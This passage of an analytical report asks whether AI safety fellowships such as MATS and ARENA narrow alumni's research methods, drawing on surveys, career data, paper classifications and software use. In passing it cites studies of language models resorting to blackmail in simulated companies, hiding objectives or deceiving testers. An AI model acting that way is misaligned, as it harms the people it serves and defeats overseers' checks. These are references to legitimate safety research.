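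By these figures, the number of participants rose by about 100, while the number in the field rose by about 50. Many of the newcomers may still have been in the program or looking for work. The fall from 80% to 75% measures a change in the share of participants who stayed in the field, so it isn't evidence that alumni's methods became more varied. The methods of those who stayed could have become more alike during the same period.

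### Employers

MATS reported that more than 200 alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in safety or security at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. This combined figure is the closest thing to a placement count by employer. About 10% of the pre-2025 alumni had co-founded safety or security start-ups that were still active.

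A combined figure is compatible with almost any degree of concentration. Suppose 200 alumni worked at the eight named organizations. If each employed 25, the effective number of employers would be 8. If one employed 150 and the other seven shared the remaining 50 equally, it would be about 1.8. Readers would need MATS to publish the count for each organization to tell these cases apart.

Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts of its own program later joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The program's fellows are therefore quite concentrated by employer. Even if every other fellow went to a different employer, Anthropic's squared share alone would be at least 0.35², or 0.1225, so the effective number of employers could not be much above 8. Some of this concentration is probably a selection effect, since people who want to work at Anthropic have a good reason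 to apply to its program.

But a shared employer is poor evidence of a shared method. Anthropic's fellows have built agents that find exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts, traced the internal steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and put 16 models into simulated companies to test whether they would resort to blackmail. Another project trained one model on number sequences generated by another and found that the first picked up the second's preference for owls. Alumni at different organizations, meanwhile, may use the same technique.

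Jobs taken after the program also make cause and effect harder to separate. If alumni at one company use similar methods two years later, they may have learned those methods on the job, or the company may have hired people who already knew them. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording each fellow's methods at the end of the program, before the new job starts.

When MATS asked alumni in 2024 about other outcomes of the program, several named organizations they had founded. The respondent from Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had helped bring it forward by more than a year. The respondent from Cadenza Labs said that probably no version of that organization would have existed without MATS. The number of new organizations doesn't measure how varied alumni's methods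 are, because a new organization can add an approach that the field lacked, but it can also hire the founders' friends from the program and continue with the methods they learned there.

### Movement between programs

The broadest set of career records comes from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs. Seven of these are MATS, ERA, PIBBSS and the research fellowships at GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), Pivotal and Apart Labs. Talos Network and Tarbell concentrate on placing people in jobs, Talos in European policy and Tarbell in journalism. The researcher who compiled the data checked each profile for other fellowships.

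| Program | Profiles | Did another program | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
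| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people attended two of the nine programs. A few people also did one program before and another after, so the last two columns can add up to more than the preceding column.

Of these people, 21.5% had done at least one other program. ERA often came first, as about a fifth of its fellows went on to another program, while MATS more often came last. The largest overlaps were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people having done both programs in each pair. Nine people had done both MATS and AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, and seven had done both MATS and ARENA. GovAI shared nine people with IAPS and seven with Talos.

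These links form two loose groups, one technical and one focused on governance, with weaker connections between them, such as the six links between MATS and ERA. If people spread methods by moving between programs, they probably do so mostly within each group. The exact counts are less reliable than this pattern. For instance, the data include nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows had done any other program. Either one person can account for several links, or the two counts followed different rules.

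MATS and SPAR had the strongest link of any two programs, but only 13 people moved between them, or 6% of the MATS profiles. Almost four-fifths of the whole sample had no second program on record. Repeat attendance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of any convergence across the field, unless LinkedIn profiles omit a great many of these moves.

Attending two programs could also broaden a person's methods. Someone who learns interpretability in SPAR and then joins a MATS stream on control knows more techniques than someone who attended only one program. But some mentors work in both programs, so a fellow could hear the same advice twice. Researchers could distinguish these cases only if attendance records included the mentor and the project.

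About 15% of the MATS profiles listed an earlier fellowship, which shows why any single program's effect is hard to measure. If these people leave MATS with similar methods, earlier training at ARENA or SPAR may be responsible. A study of MATS should record each fellow's previous training and check whether the results change when those with earlier fellowships are left out.

The researcher also estimated that about 80% of the people in the sample were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. About 4.5%, or 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. These numbers are rough because the researcher used AI tools to extract the data, judged each case quickly and had no formal definition of work in AI safety.

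### Remarks about absorbing world-models

Some alumni have described how the program changed the way they think, which gives information on framings that employers and attendance records don't. In the 2024 survey, one told MATS that the most valuable part had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". They attributed this mostly to mentorship and said it was how they had built the picture of the transformer (the standard language model architecture) that they used in their research. Another said the biggest benefit was a better picture of the field, gained through "an osmosis process" from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties.

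Kidd gives a similar account from the program's side, arguing that producing a researcher often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors, and that this includes "illegible knowledge transfer". Unwritten knowledge is especially likely to include framings, such as a sense of which problems matter and which results deserve attention. It is also hard for a fellow to examine critically because there is no text to disagree with.

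These remarks are evidence that some alumni took over parts of other people's views, but only weak evidence that alumni converged. MATS chose which comments to publish, and the alumni did not say whose world-models they had absorbed, so they may have absorbed different ones. The respondent who described osmosis had learned from many people, which might produce a common view of the field or an unusual combination of several views. Alumni can also understand a view without adopting it, a distinction central to MATS's advice to "download but don't defer".

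A few alumni have described what they would have done without the program, which is closer to the evidence needed to test for homogenization. MATS quotes Thomas Larsen, a fellow in 2022 and 2023, as saying that the alternative was to study infra-Bayesianism alone, out of a liking for mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how agents can reason when they cannot describe their environment exactly. Larsen credits the program with a much deeper view of the alignment problem and a focus on its most important parts. The program apparently drew Larsen away from a rare approach. This fits the suspicion that training narrows the range of methods, but it would also happen if the approach was a poor use of Larsen's time.

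In the 2024 survey, one respondent told MATS that they probably would not have gone into technical research without the program, and that they were unsure whether the change was for the better. Another said that MATS had taken time they would have spent learning to code. They still expected to spend about the same time on programming overall, because they would probably have done some theoretical work on agents later anyway. The program seems to have changed the order of this second respondent's work more than its content.

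The careers of Evan Hubinger's fellows are evidence that fellows don't simply copy their mentor. According to MATS, Johannes Treutlein wrote a paper with Hubinger on the risks of using models as predictors, then one on scoring rules that reward honest predictions. Nina Panickssery published a technique for steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations. Jesse Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training and went on to lead Timaeus. Their methods differ even though they had the same mentor. However, these examples come from testimonials that MATS selected for its homepage, where people with a distinctive achievement are more likely to appear than those who continued their mentor's project.

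MATS has also asked fellows to rate their own progress. In the Winter 2023-24 cohort, fellows reported an average improvement of 1.53 points out of 10 in the depth of their technical skills, 1.93 in the breadth of their knowledge, 1.35 in research taste (the ability to judge which projects are worth doing), and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change (an account of how their research would reduce risk). The last two ratings come close to measuring a change in framing, but they measure only how much fellows think they improved, so fellows whose tastes converged could give the same ratings as fellows whose tastes diverged.

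### Missing alumni

All these sources leave out a large share of alumni. In the 2024 survey, 72 people responded, or 46% of those eligible, so about 85 did not. Of the respondents, 78% worked in alignment, but the share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS's later retention figures suggest that the true share was nearer the top of this range, but there is no similar check for any question about methods.

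MATS (2026) warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer the 2025 survey, and advised treating the results as an upper bound. That advice makes sense for outcomes such as employment, but the direction of the error is less certain for convergence. People who have left the field or taken up unusual work have less reason to answer, and their absence would make alumni look more alike than they are. But employees of AI companies might also decline, because they are busy or can't discuss their work. If many of them use the same methods, their absence would make alumni look more varied than they are.

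If alumni who use some methods are more likely to answer a survey, the results can show a marked concentration that does not exist. Suppose that 100 alumni are divided equally among five methods, so that the effective number of methods is 5. If 70% of those who use two of the methods respond, but only 20% of the others do, the effective number among the 40 respondents will be 3.6. The overall response rate of 40% is close to what MATS achieved in 2024.

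The LinkedIn data have similar gaps. The researcher who compiled them estimated that they cover between a third and a half of all alumni. They include 218 MATS profiles, while the program counted 446 fellows at about the same time. People who have left AI safety may no longer list a fellowship in it, and senior researchers may remove theirs to avoid unsolicited messages. Missing the people who left probably makes the 80% retention estimate too high. People are also less likely to list less selective programs, which would make the 21.5% repeat attendance figure too low and hide some links between programs, especially those with introductory programs.

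Researchers could reduce both problems by combining sources. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, since the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. A program could also collect papers by alumni who did not answer the survey and compare their methods with those of respondents. This comparison would miss alumni who have published nothing or whose employers keep their work private.

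### Questions that would measure a change in method

A survey could ask about methods directly. The most useful time to begin is at admission, because people asked two years later may remember their earlier work in terms they learned from the program. The same people should then answer again at the end of the program and a year or two afterwards. Suitable questions would include:

1. What were your last two research projects, and what procedure did you use to answer the main question in each?
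2. Which of these projects did you carry out with a mentor from the program, and who chose the method?
3. For each method you use now, did you first learn it before the program, from your mentor, from another fellow or in a later job?
4. Which methods have you stopped using since you applied, and why?
5. If you are not admitted, what will you work on over the next six months, and how? (This question is for applicants only.)
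6. Suppose a model behaves well in every test, but you suspect that it is hiding something. What would you do first, and what result would change your mind?
7. Whose comments do you seek before you start a project?

The first two questions would separate the methods alumni choose from those they used because a mentor assigned them. The third and fourth would help show whether a change came from the program, and whether alumni added new methods or replaced old ones. The fifth would record each person's plans in advance, so hindsight could not alter the record. Many applicants may be too uncertain to answer it well, or may describe the project they think the program wants, so it would be better to ask after admission decisions are final but before applicants learn of them.

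The sixth question, on framing, would give everyone the same problem, so differences in topic could not explain differences in their answers. Coders who did not know which answers came from alumni could record whether each person would look inside the model, design a new test, change the training or question whether the problem was well posed. If mentors answered as well, researchers could check whether fellows' answers had moved toward those of their own mentor or toward the average of all mentors. The seventh question would show whether people who consult each other also come to use similar methods.

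MATS already does some of the follow-up with alumni that measuring convergence would require. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* drew on a survey at the end of the extension phase in July 2024, and on further surveys and interviews about five months later. In September 2026, MATS advertised a job building a system to track fellows' careers and research (*Impact Analyst*, 2026). The advertisement describes the program's understanding of its own impact as "more qualitative than it should be". The job includes checking self-reported data against the judgment of informed evaluators and estimating what would have happened without the program. The advertisement does not mention similarity of methods, but the same system could record each fellow's methods at admission and after the program.

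## Topics and methods in papers by alumni

Papers are more direct evidence about methods than surveys or job titles, because authors have to describe the procedure they used. MATS tracks its alumni's publications but has released only counts of papers and citations, which don't show what methods the alumni used.

### Who has published

The tracker has 584 entries and covers cohorts 5.0 to 9.0. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of a May 2026 analysis, sorts people by the latest cohort they attended.

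| Latest cohort | People | With a publication | Share | Median publications | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 19 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |
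| All | 382 | 215 | 56% | | |

The other 202 entries are presumably repeats, since someone who attended two cohorts could have an entry for each. The papers in the tracker provide no information about the methods of the remaining 167 people, or 44%.

Seventy-five of those 167 were in cohort 9.0. MATS points out that they had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6.0. (Another table in the same analysis gives 13 published fellows for 9.0 instead of 12.) Including this cohort now would mean judging it by its fastest publishers, who probably favor methods that give results within a few months. But lack of time doesn't explain every missing publication, because 16 of the 42 people in the 6.0 row had none. Someone who writes confidential policy advice, or works for a company that keeps its research private, could use unusual methods for years without appearing in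 a study of papers.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey provides a rough check on the tracker. 64% of respondents from MATS 6.0 and 70% from MATS 7.0 reported a publication, very close to the tracker's figures. But all six respondents from MATS 5.0 had published, compared with 54% of that group in the tracker. With so few respondents this could be chance, or people with papers may be more willing to answer.

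### How the extension filters alumni

In each of the four cohorts with an extension phase (the rows ending in .1), people who had taken the extension were more likely to have published than those who had not. The gap is widest in cohort 6, where 31 of the 33 people in the 6.1 row had published, compared with 26 of the 42 in the 6.0 row. Across all four cohorts, 75% of people who took the extension had published, compared with 59% of those who did not.

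Extra time accounts for some of this. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows in the 5.1 extension generally felt that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. But the extension is also selective. To join 5.1, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding, and a research plan that impressed the alumni and contractors who graded it. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. The funding generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two grantmakers that support AI safety work. In MATS's report on the Winter 2023-24 cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues say that the Long-Term Future Fund approved 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. One grantmaker may therefore have funded most of that extension.

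Selection by mentors, graders and funders could make alumni look alike without changing anyone's methods. If they all prefer a certain kind of project, fellows with such projects get more time and publish more papers, while fellows with other interests leave after ten weeks and may never publish their work.

The distortion may be small, though. Suppose 60 fellows are split evenly among six methods. Everyone who uses one of two favored methods gets an extension, but only half of the others do. Among the 40 extension fellows, the effective number of methods is 5.3 instead of 6. If 90% of the extension fellows and 60% of those who left publish, the effective number among all published fellows is 5.95. This would create some false convergence in a study of extension fellows alone, but hardly any in a study of all published alumni. Counting papers instead of people could increase the distortion,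 because extension fellows may write more papers. The median is three papers in the 6.1 row and one in the 6.0 row.

There is also some evidence that graders' preferences don't determine who publishes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared research plan scores in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 with fellows' later publications. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to +0.08, so fellows with highly rated plans were about as likely to publish as other fellows.

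The extension could make fellows' methods either more alike or less alike. Fellows see less of their mentors and work more independently, and one fellow, Sara Price, valued the chance to collaborate with people in other streams. But MATS found that conference deadlines influenced what fellows focused on, and one of the two deadlines it mentions for 5.1 was for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms by which a model produces its output.

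Comparing cohorts is also difficult because most people now take the extension. About half of the people in the two cohort 5 rows had taken it, compared with 78% in the cohort 8 rows. A researcher who compared all published alumni from each cohort could mistake this change in who continues for a change in methods.

### Classifications of AI safety papers

No published study appears to have sorted alumni's papers by topic or method. The closest substitute is MATS's count of presentations in the Winter 2023-24 cohort, 52% of which featured interpretability. Rocket and colleagues add that 37% featured mechanistic interpretability, and that MATS planned to reduce this share by choosing different mentors. They also worried that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field, since the program had about 60 fellows and the field only about 500 technical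 researchers.

Classifications of the wider field are more developed. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, but their data are also a useful baseline for alumni. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. One language model selected papers that seemed to be mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, and a second model removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The second model also assigned each paper to one subdomain and recorded all the methods and kinds of evidence in the paper.

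| Papers | Automated metrics | Model internals | Attacks | Human studies | Data from participants | Deployed systems | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.8% | 37.6% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Ethics | 68.5% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Published safety research thus uses quite uniform evidence, whoever trained the authors. If 94% of alumni's papers relied on automated metrics, they would match the field. Topics are concentrated too, with interpretability accounting for 35% of the safety papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 19%, and training models to be aligned for 18%. Measured by the sum of squared shares, the papers are as concentrated across the 19 subdomains as if they were split evenly among 4.9.

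The field's 35% for interpretability is not comparable with the 52% for MATS presentations. The 35% covers six years of conference papers, each assigned a single subdomain, while the 52% covers one winter's talks and includes any talk that featured interpretability. Silva and Oduro also found that safety research shifted over the six years from understanding models toward attacking and constraining them, so interpretability's share of the field's papers depends on the year.

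Their study also measured something close to framing, the words abstracts used to describe problems. Safety abstracts tended to use words for what a model does, such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts used words for who is affected, such as "groups" and "bias". Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities. Alumni who describe problems as properties of models are therefore following a convention of the whole field, which they could have learned from almost any safety paper.

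The data have two weaknesses as a baseline for alumni. First, they cover only conference papers, and only two of the 2,182 safety papers have control as their main subdomain. Alumni papers on control would therefore have almost nothing to be compared with, although oversight and control was the largest MATS track in Winter 2024-25. Second, the labels may not be reliable. A language model from a second company agreed well with the first screening (a kappa of 0.89) but less well on which papers to keep at the second stage (0.46). The study's main text gives no agreement figure for subdomains or methods, the labels that matter most for alumni.

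Roytburg and Miller instead studied who writes papers with whom. Among 4,564 authors with at least two papers on AI safety or ethics, they found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. They also tested how far the two fields depend on a few intermediaries. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety researchers and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the network having a few extremely well-connected people rather than from the divide between the fields.

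A co-authorship study of alumni would need the same test, because a mentor who writes papers with dozens of fellows would make alumni look close-knit under almost any labels. It would also need a different rule for whom to include, because Roytburg and Miller's two-paper requirement left out 78% of authors and would remove many recent alumni. Co-authorship could show only how methods might spread, since people who write together may contribute different skills.

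The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has categories that could be used to sort alumni's papers. One of them, *Pragmatic interpretability*, covers researchers who use light tools such as probes and steering on practical safety problems, instead of trying to reverse-engineer a model completely. Its page describes the approach and how it is supposed to reduce risk, names some of the people involved, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on it full-time, and lists outputs, including work outside conferences. The category is narrower than the single "interpretability" label in Silva and Oduro's scheme. The review's staff estimates could also provide a rough baseline for counts of people.

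However, the category combines a goal, a set of tools and a theory of how research helps, so a coder using it could not tell whether two alumni shared a topic, a method or a framing. The listed outputs also include work by alumni. One, a paper on auditing language models for hidden objectives, has 35 authors, including the former MATS fellows Hoagy Cunningham, Meg Tong and Johannes Treutlein. Researchers would have to remove such papers before using the rest as a comparison.

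### Listing alumni's papers

A study of alumni would start with a list of everyone who attended a program, so that people who have published nothing are still counted. The researchers would then search for each person's papers, preprints and forum posts over a fixed period, such as the two years after the program ended, so that early and late cohorts have the same time to publish.

MATS has the names for its tracker data but removed them for the released analysis. Outside researchers could start from the research page on MATS's website, which gives each paper's authors and date and usually says which authors were fellows. The page shows only highlights of the full output, and its labels need checking. Alex Cloud is listed as a fellow on one recent paper but only as an author on another. Another paper lists an author called Chen Yueh-Han and a fellow called John Chen, apparently the same person.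 A simple search for matching names would miss cases where the names differ like this.

MATS published a list of all the projects from its summer 2025 cohort, which had 98 fellows. The list includes projects that never became papers. To check whether projects that use certain methods are more likely to be published, researchers could code the method of every project and compare those that led to papers with those that didn't.

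### Separating program projects from later work

The next step is to set aside papers that began as program projects, because these mostly reflect the mentor's choices. According to Rocket and colleagues, MATS chose its mentors first and then selected fellows to the mentors' specifications, reasoning that "mentors are the best judge of contributors to their research projects". When MATS asked mentors about the program's biggest effect, one named a line of work on steering vectors, and another named a project on benchmarking interpretability that would not otherwise have happened. If five fellows write papers with steering vectors under the same mentor, the papers may reflect one person's decision, and they don't show what any of the five would choose alone.

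Acknowledgments can identify a paper as a program project, and contribution statements can show who designed it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of AI agents, acknowledges that MATS paid stipends to two of its authors. According to the contribution statement, one of the two led the project and developed the methodology, with contributions from the supervisors. If a paper has no contribution statement, researchers could ask its authors.

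The publication date can't replace this step, because program projects often appear long after the program. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* that fellows in that stream often use the extension to finish their paper, and sometimes publish a second. According to MATS's alumni profile *Adam Karvonen*, Karvonen worked on evaluating sparse autoencoders in Nanda's stream in summer 2024, and planned to release the resulting set of tests during the 6.1 extension. Karvonen had done independent interpretability research before joining MATS, so even a later interpretability paper would be poor evidence that the program had changed the choice of subject.

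It would be best to divide papers into four groups: program projects, later papers with the same mentor, later papers with other people from the program, and later papers with none of them. The last group is the most informative about what alumni do when they can choose, but it would probably be small and would still include papers whose method an employer chose. The auditing paper has 35 authors, so it provides very little evidence of how any one of them prefers to work. Separately analyzing papers with an alumnus as first author would reduce this problem.

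### Coding topic and method separately

Two coders would then give each paper one label for its question and another for its main procedure. They should read the methods section as well as the abstract, since many abstracts describe the procedure only briefly. A third label could record what the paper treats as a result, which would give some evidence on framing.

Papers on MATS's research page show how these labels would work. *HireWatch* tests whether language models obey American employment law when they choose interview questions. *CIAware-Bench* tests whether models notice that a safety system has altered their actions. The topics are unrelated, but in each case the authors built a benchmark and ran it on a range of models. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* were written by the same three people and share a topic, but use different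 methods. Both examine whether an inspector could use electricity consumption to find hidden AI computation. The first searches simulated power readings for the repeating pattern of a training run. The second derives a limit on how much computation could stay hidden and includes measurements on real chips.

The page has 20 entries dated from mid-September 2026 onward. Going by the abstracts, eight describe training or fine-tuning language models and studying the results, and six introduce a benchmark. Two papers are in both groups. The topics vary much more and include medical privacy, terrorism and the distribution of wealth after human labor loses its value. This fits the suspicion that alumni share methods more than topics. But MATS selected the papers, most are probably program projects, and benchmarks and fine-tuning are also common among other researchers. Only a comparison with those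 researchers could show whether the numbers are unusual.

### Matching papers and comparing the spread

The researchers would pair each alumni paper with a paper on the same topic, from the same year, whose authors did not attend a program. The year matters because AI research changes abruptly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five conferences. Fewer than 340 a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. If the researchers paired alumni papers from 2025 with other people's papers from 2022, a shift toward language models across the field would look like convergence among alumni.

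The type of venue should match too. Khanbayov and Kurban note that authors at the language-processing conference ACL tend to label papers by task, while those at the machine-learning conference ICML tend to do so by method. A coder relying on keywords could mistake this difference in labeling for a difference in research.

Deciding how narrowly to define a topic is harder. If the topic is as narrow as "whether sparse autoencoders find readable features", every paper on it uses sparse autoencoders, so the two groups will automatically have the same methods. If it is as broad as "AI safety", the groups may differ in method only because alumni study different questions. A topic such as "detecting deception in language models" is more useful, since researchers could study it with probes, behavioral tests or an analysis of the training data. The study should repeat the comparison with broader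 and narrower topics. Matching papers by topic also removes any convergence in the choice of topics, so the study would have to measure that separately.

Deciding who counts as an outsider is also difficult. Roytburg, for example, published the co-authorship study with Miller in 2025 and was then listed as a MATS fellow on a paper in September 2026. The natural criterion is an author's status when the paper appeared, but the researchers should check whether leaving out future fellows changes the result. They should also leave out papers by program mentors, because alumni may have learned their methods from those mentors. The outside authors should have about as much research experience as the alumni, since a beginner and a professor may choose different methods for reasons unrelated to a program. Some alumni papers will have no suitable match, and the study should report how many and on which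 topics.

Suppose the researchers find 100 pairs. Among the alumni papers, five methods account for 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 papers, so the effective number of methods is 3.6. Among the matched papers, the same methods account for 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15, for an effective number of 4.8. Comparing groups of equal size largely removes the distortion that small samples cause. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers would randomly swap the "alumnus" and "outsider" labels within pairs and recalculate the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If a gap as large as the real one rarely appeared, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers should swap the labels together for all pairs that involve fellows from the same stream, because those fellows don't choose their methods independently.

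A gap that passed this test would show that alumni's methods are more concentrated than those of comparable researchers on the same topics, but it could still be a selection effect. Applying the same matching to any papers alumni published before admission would help test for this. A similar gap in those papers would suggest that the program had admitted people who already used similar methods. If the gap appeared only afterward, the program would be a more likely cause, although alumni also start their first jobs at about that time. This check would exclude alumni who had not published before the program, whose methods it may influence most.

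## Shared software, models and tests in alumni research

Readers of a paper will rarely disagree about which software it used, though they may disagree about its main method. Researchers usually keep their code in a repository, an online folder with a dated history of every change. Most of this research uses Python, and a Python repository normally includes a short file listing its dependencies, the libraries of ready-made code it needs to run. A program can read thousands of these files. In their papers, researchers also tend to name the language models and test sets they used, because the results would make little sense otherwise.

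Authors are less careful about citing software. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a record in an index of scientific software, shows about 1.9 million monthly downloads of the testing library Inspect in autumn 2025 and no citations, though the index may have missed some. The dated history is another advantage over prose because it can show whether someone used a library before joining a program.

Lists of dependencies still need cleaning. The record for Inspect includes dozens of packages that it needs only indirectly. It also includes LangChain, a library for building AI agents, which appears only in the requirements for one of Inspect's examples. An analyst should count only the libraries that a project's own code loads. Many researchers also work in notebooks, which mix code with text, and may install libraries there without listing them in a separate file.

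### The main tools

TransformerLens lets researchers load an open language model, record its internal activations, and edit, remove or replace them while the model runs. Neel Nanda created it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. According to its documentation, excellent public software existed for using and training models, but very little existed for examining their internals. Nanda modeled TransformerLens's core features on Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own researchers, so software as well as mentors could spread some of that team's way of working.

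SAELens is for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders. PyPI's *SAE Lens* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as maintainers. The nnsight library overlaps with TransformerLens, but according to PyPI's *nnsight*, it works with any model built in PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. It can also use remote machines to run models too large for the user's computer. A team at Northeastern University originally developed nnsight.

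Inspect is software for building and running repeatable tests of language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it publicly in May 2024. In 2026 AISI counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect and more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, also founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops software for testing AI.

Petri is an automated testing tool in which an "auditor" model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception and sycophancy. It came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic released it in October 2025. The release announcement, *Petri*, describes a trial on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the nonprofit took over its development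 in May 2026. Petri is built on Inspect (AlternativeTo, *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, 2025), so a project that uses Petri will usually appear to use both.

### What ARENA teaches and MATS supplies

ARENA is the easiest program to study for this purpose because its exercises are public. In ARENA 2.0, an early version of the course, participants used the TransformerLens library to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Participants therefore learned about a library, a model and a test task together.

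ARENA chose its libraries deliberately. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that a set of exercises on one interpretability paper had the secondary goal of introducing nnsight, as an earlier set had introduced TransformerLens. ARENA's chapter on evaluations, written with Apollo Research, also teaches Inspect.

In early 2026 ARENA added eight sets of exercises. According to *New ARENA material*, participants build a small version of Petri using Inspect and then use Petri itself. They also learn circuit-tracer, a library for attribution graphs, partial maps of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Anthropic lists both Petri and its open-source circuit-tracing work among its fellows' output, so one program now teaches tools that came from another. Three-fifths of the exercises in the new alignment science chapter draw directly on Anthropic's alignment science blog.

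The *ARENA 7.0 call for applicants* lists MATS, LASR and Pivotal among the places ARENA alumni have gone. A MATS alumnus may therefore have learned TransformerLens at ARENA, or from ARENA's online exercises, which leave no attendance record. Some people in any comparison group will have done the same exercises, so the measured effect of attending ARENA would understate the effect of its course.

MATS has no comparable public course. Its largest track, Empirical, covers topics from interpretability to AI control, and MATS says the track is "defined by its methods rather than any single research agenda." It expects fellows to use machine-learning engineering as their main tool, and lists evaluation suites and open-source software among possible project outputs. MATS does not say what the infrastructure shared by Anthropic's mentors includes. If it includes private code, that code may not appear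 in a public repository, and alumni could share more tools than appear in their dependency lists.

### Usage figures

Downloads are the most widely available measure of use. The most recent figures come from pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* and from DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), *sae-lens* (2026) and *nnsight* (2026). Earlier figures for SAELens and nnsight are in Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* and *nnsight*.

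| Tool | Earlier downloads | Later downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1,939,719 a month (autumn 2025) | 3,685,829 in 30 days (September 2026) |
| TransformerLens | | 19,350 a week (April 30, 2026) |
| SAELens | 2,577 a month (June 2024) | 18,241 a week (May 1, 2026) |
| nnsight | 2,970 a month (June 2024) | 6,807 a week (March 20, 2026) |

Downloads of nnsight grew roughly tenfold in under two years, and downloads of SAELens about thirtyfold, but SAELens was only two months old at the first count, and the figures come from different services. Inspect had more than 40 times as many weekly downloads as TransformerLens.

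These download counts don't measure how many people use each tool. Many projects run automatic checks that reinstall every library whenever someone changes the code, and pepy.tech includes this traffic. According to PyPI Stats, some organizations also keep complete copies of the public package index, and these copies download every new version of every package. This would inflate the count for a library with frequent releases. SAELens had 239 versions by May 2026, and TransformerLens had 63.

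The download counts also overlap. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens on a new machine normally downloads both. At most, 18,241 of the 19,350 weekly TransformerLens downloads came with SAELens, which would leave about 1,100 requested separately. The number requested separately is probably higher, because many SAELens users would already have had TransformerLens installed.

Counts of dependent repositories would be more useful, but the available counts are old and small. In June 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed one repository and two packages that depended on nnsight, and two packages that depended on SAELens.

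None of these figures separates alumni from other researchers, so they can't show whether alumni depend on the tools more than anyone else. Ecosyste.ms lists the usernames of people who reported problems with Inspect or proposed changes to it. Researchers could match these usernames with a list of alumni, but they would mainly learn who helps build Inspect, and most people who use a library never contribute to it.

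### Measuring the overlap

A study could instead start from repositories. For each alumni project, the researchers would record the specialized libraries, the base models (the language models that the project studied or trained further) and the test sets. They would do the same for outsiders' projects, matched by topic and year as with papers. Jaccard similarity then measures how much any two projects have in common:

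J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

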